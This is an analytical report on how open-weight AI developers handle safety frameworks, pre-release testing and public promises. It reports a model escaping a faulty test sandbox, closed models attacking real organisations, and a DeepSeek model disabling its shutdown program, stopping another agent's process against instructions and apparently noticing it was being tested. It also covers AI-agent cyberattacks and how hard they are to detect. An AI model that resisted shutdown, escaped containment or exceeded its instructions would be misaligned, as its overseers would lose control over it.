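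Some outside testing in China doesn't give users results they can use to choose between models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk. But CAICT left the models' names out of most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies can still learn from such tests privately.

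### DeepSeek before its policy

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, a year before it posted its rules on publishing weights. DeepSeek said the model was only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. It acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, but said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible.

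Transformer also thought that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If so, DeepSeek did no great harm by saying nothing, but outsiders had to guess this from the model's general ability, which DeepSeek could have prevented by publishing a page of results. The following spring, the Safety Index found that DeepSeek had published no such results for V4 either. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 promises a summary of the assessment with every general-purpose model, which would be a large change if the company puts it into practice.

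### Three findings about published models

Outsiders have had to supply much of the evidence about how these models behave. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model off the internet during a test. The finding was Frontier Security's, as Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* makes clear, though people often describe this as a British government test because AISI had developed the sandbox. According to Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, the sandbox was badly configured and the model didn't break into anyone else's systems.

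Moonshot broke no promise when Kimi K3 escaped a faulty sandbox during Frontier Security's test. The company had said that it didn't intend to advance the frontier of cyber capability, and finding a gap in a faulty sandbox doesn't advance it. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did worse in similar incidents, going on to attack real organisations. But OpenAI and Anthropic could pause the models involved, while Moonshot couldn't recall the public version of Kimi K3 that Frontier Security had tested. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported Frontier Security's view that the escape showed insufficient cyber controls, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides most such controls.

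In October the Beijing company Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. In one, the model learned that a program was about to shut it down. It disabled that program in 39% of trials, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In a separate long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun thought the model's drive to finish a job could outweigh caution, but also found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several tests.

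The fall from 39% to 2% is encouraging for businesses that write good instructions. But DeepSeek can't make people who run the weights include such an instruction, so it would have to train the model to accept a shutdown without one. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and took no money from the company, so its results are about as independent as such tests get. It warned, however, that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

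DeepSeek had made no public promise about shutdown when Fangcun ran its tests. Its December policy covers loss of control, so outsiders can compare Fangcun's 39% with whatever DeepSeek reports about its next model.

The third finding concerns actual attacks. In late October the security company CrowdStrike said that a hacking group with links to China had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a person stepping in at important decisions. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had got into nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike hadn't seen the group use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets had grown.

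The reports don't establish that DeepSeek's open weights caused these attacks, because they don't say whether the hackers downloaded the model or used it through a hosted service. The hackers might also have managed with another model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the attack software can also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights is open to criticism either way, but its monitoring is open to criticism only if the hackers used its own service.

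Noticing the attacks there wouldn't have been easy. The planning part of the software sent the model about 1.4 billion tokens during one break-in. Customers of OpenRouter alone put 33.6 trillion tokens through V4.1 Flash-1017 in the week after its release, about 24,000 times as many. DeepSeek would have had to recognise the attack from the content of the requests rather than their volume. A promise to monitor its hosted service would be worth more if DeepSeek reported how often it finds and blocks such customers, as OpenAI does.

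The attack software was also released openly. Its author withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

The clearest missed promise was made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where seven of the nine companies in the Safety Index promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence sixteen months after that deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published one, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Mistral may have prepared a framework for European officials, and Z.ai has helped write general guidance for open developers, but neither is the public framework they promised.

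The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which did publish frameworks, had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Rewriting a promise before it applies doesn't technically break it, so counting only broken promises would make these companies' records look better than they should. Mistral and DeepSeek had made no such pledge.

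Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is consistent with what it had promised. According to the Index, Meta found that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards, so releasing the weights would have been hard to reconcile with Meta's framework. The test results don't prove that this is why Meta kept the model closed.

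OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both delayed releasing open weights to finish testing, and both then published what they had found. But Thinking Machines published only some results when it released Inkling's weights. Its full assessment followed sixteen days later, when it was too late for outsiders' objections to its reasoning to make a difference for that model. DeepSeek hasn't yet had the chance to keep or break its new policy, but it removed the text within a day, which makes it harder to hold the company to the policy.

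The table sets these records beside each developer's form and country. "None found" means that the institute found nothing by June 2026.

| Developer | Country and legal form | Framework or rule | Tests of dangerous abilities | Outsiders involved before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US; benefit corporation under a non-profit | Published | gpt-oss, including after hostile fine-tuning | Three reviewers of the method |
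| Thinking Machines Lab | US; benefit corporation, according to press reports | Release principles published | Inkling, in full after release | Four testing organisations |
| Meta | US; ordinary listed company | Published | Muse Spark, weights withheld | Some external evaluation |
| Mistral | France; ordinary company | None found | None found for Mistral Large 3 | Not public |
| DeepSeek | China; ordinary company | Posted and removed in December 2026 | None found for V4 | Concordia AI assessed one model |
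| Z.ai | China; ordinary company | None found | One cyber benchmark for GLM-5 | Not public |
| Moonshot | China; ordinary company | One stated aim, on cyber | Own cyber benchmark for Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | China; ordinary listed company | None found | None found for Qwen 3.5 Max | Not public |

### Whether form, mission, size or country explains it

At first glance, legal form seems to matter. The two benefit corporations in the table published the most thorough tests of open-weight models, and Anthropic, another benefit corporation, leads the Safety Index. The Index result is partly circular, because one indicator measures whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit, but this explains little of the result. Without the whole governance area, and with the remaining letter grades converted back into numbers, the companies rank in the same order,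 except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie.

The other evidence that legal form matters is weaker. Ordinary companies rank anywhere from third to last, with Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company, in third place. OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss in August 2025, two months before it took its present form, so the foundation's new powers can't have been the reason for it. People who worry about safety may also be more likely to set up a benefit corporation, in which case the founders' views would explain both the form and the tests.

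A change of ownership doesn't explain why DeepSeek and Meta changed their behaviour. DeepSeek released V3.2 without reported tests and posted a detailed policy a year later, with the same mission and the same founder in control. Meta promised open models and later withheld one under the same controlling shareholder. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, attributes DeepSeek's policy to models that can now write code and operate software by themselves, and to the Chinese standards committee's September warning about such models. It says Chinese companies had previously treated open releases abroad as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals, which would explain why they published so few tests.

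A mission of openness doesn't seem to prevent careful testing, since Thinking Machines has both. DeepSeek and Mistral have kept publishing weights, as their supporters expect, and have the two lowest scores in the Index. The companies' missions are too vague to distinguish them. It mattered more that Thinking Machines had written down how evidence of danger would limit its openness.

Size and money explain less than one might expect. Alibaba, one of the richest companies on the list, could easily pay for a study like OpenAI's. Thinking Machines is an exceptionally well-funded start-up. Lack of money is a better excuse for a university group or volunteer project than for any company in the table.

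In June 2026, all five companies with a published framework were American, and the four without one were Chinese or French. The same five also train the largest models and are the ones that California's law very probably covers. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of nationality from the effects of computing power and regulation. California's law can't be the whole explanation, because Meta published its framework months before the law passed. French nationality can't explain much either, because Mistral is the only French company.

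Model capability probably explains more than any of these. Companies had more reason to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks and weapons as the models came closer to being able to, and Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai and DeepSeek all took new precautions within a few months in 2026. But over the same months China was drafting export controls and AI agents were attacking real organisations, so capability, legal pressure and alarm all increased together. Capability also doesn't explain why Mistral still hadn't published the framework it had promised, when companies with both weaker and stronger models had published theirs.

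Legal form might matter most when a company's managers want to publish a model despite test results that weigh against release. OpenAI's foundation could then overrule the managers, whereas at DeepSeek or Meta the person who controls the company would decide. No such case seems to have become public for an open-weight model, so the public record doesn't yet show whether the foundation would use its power.
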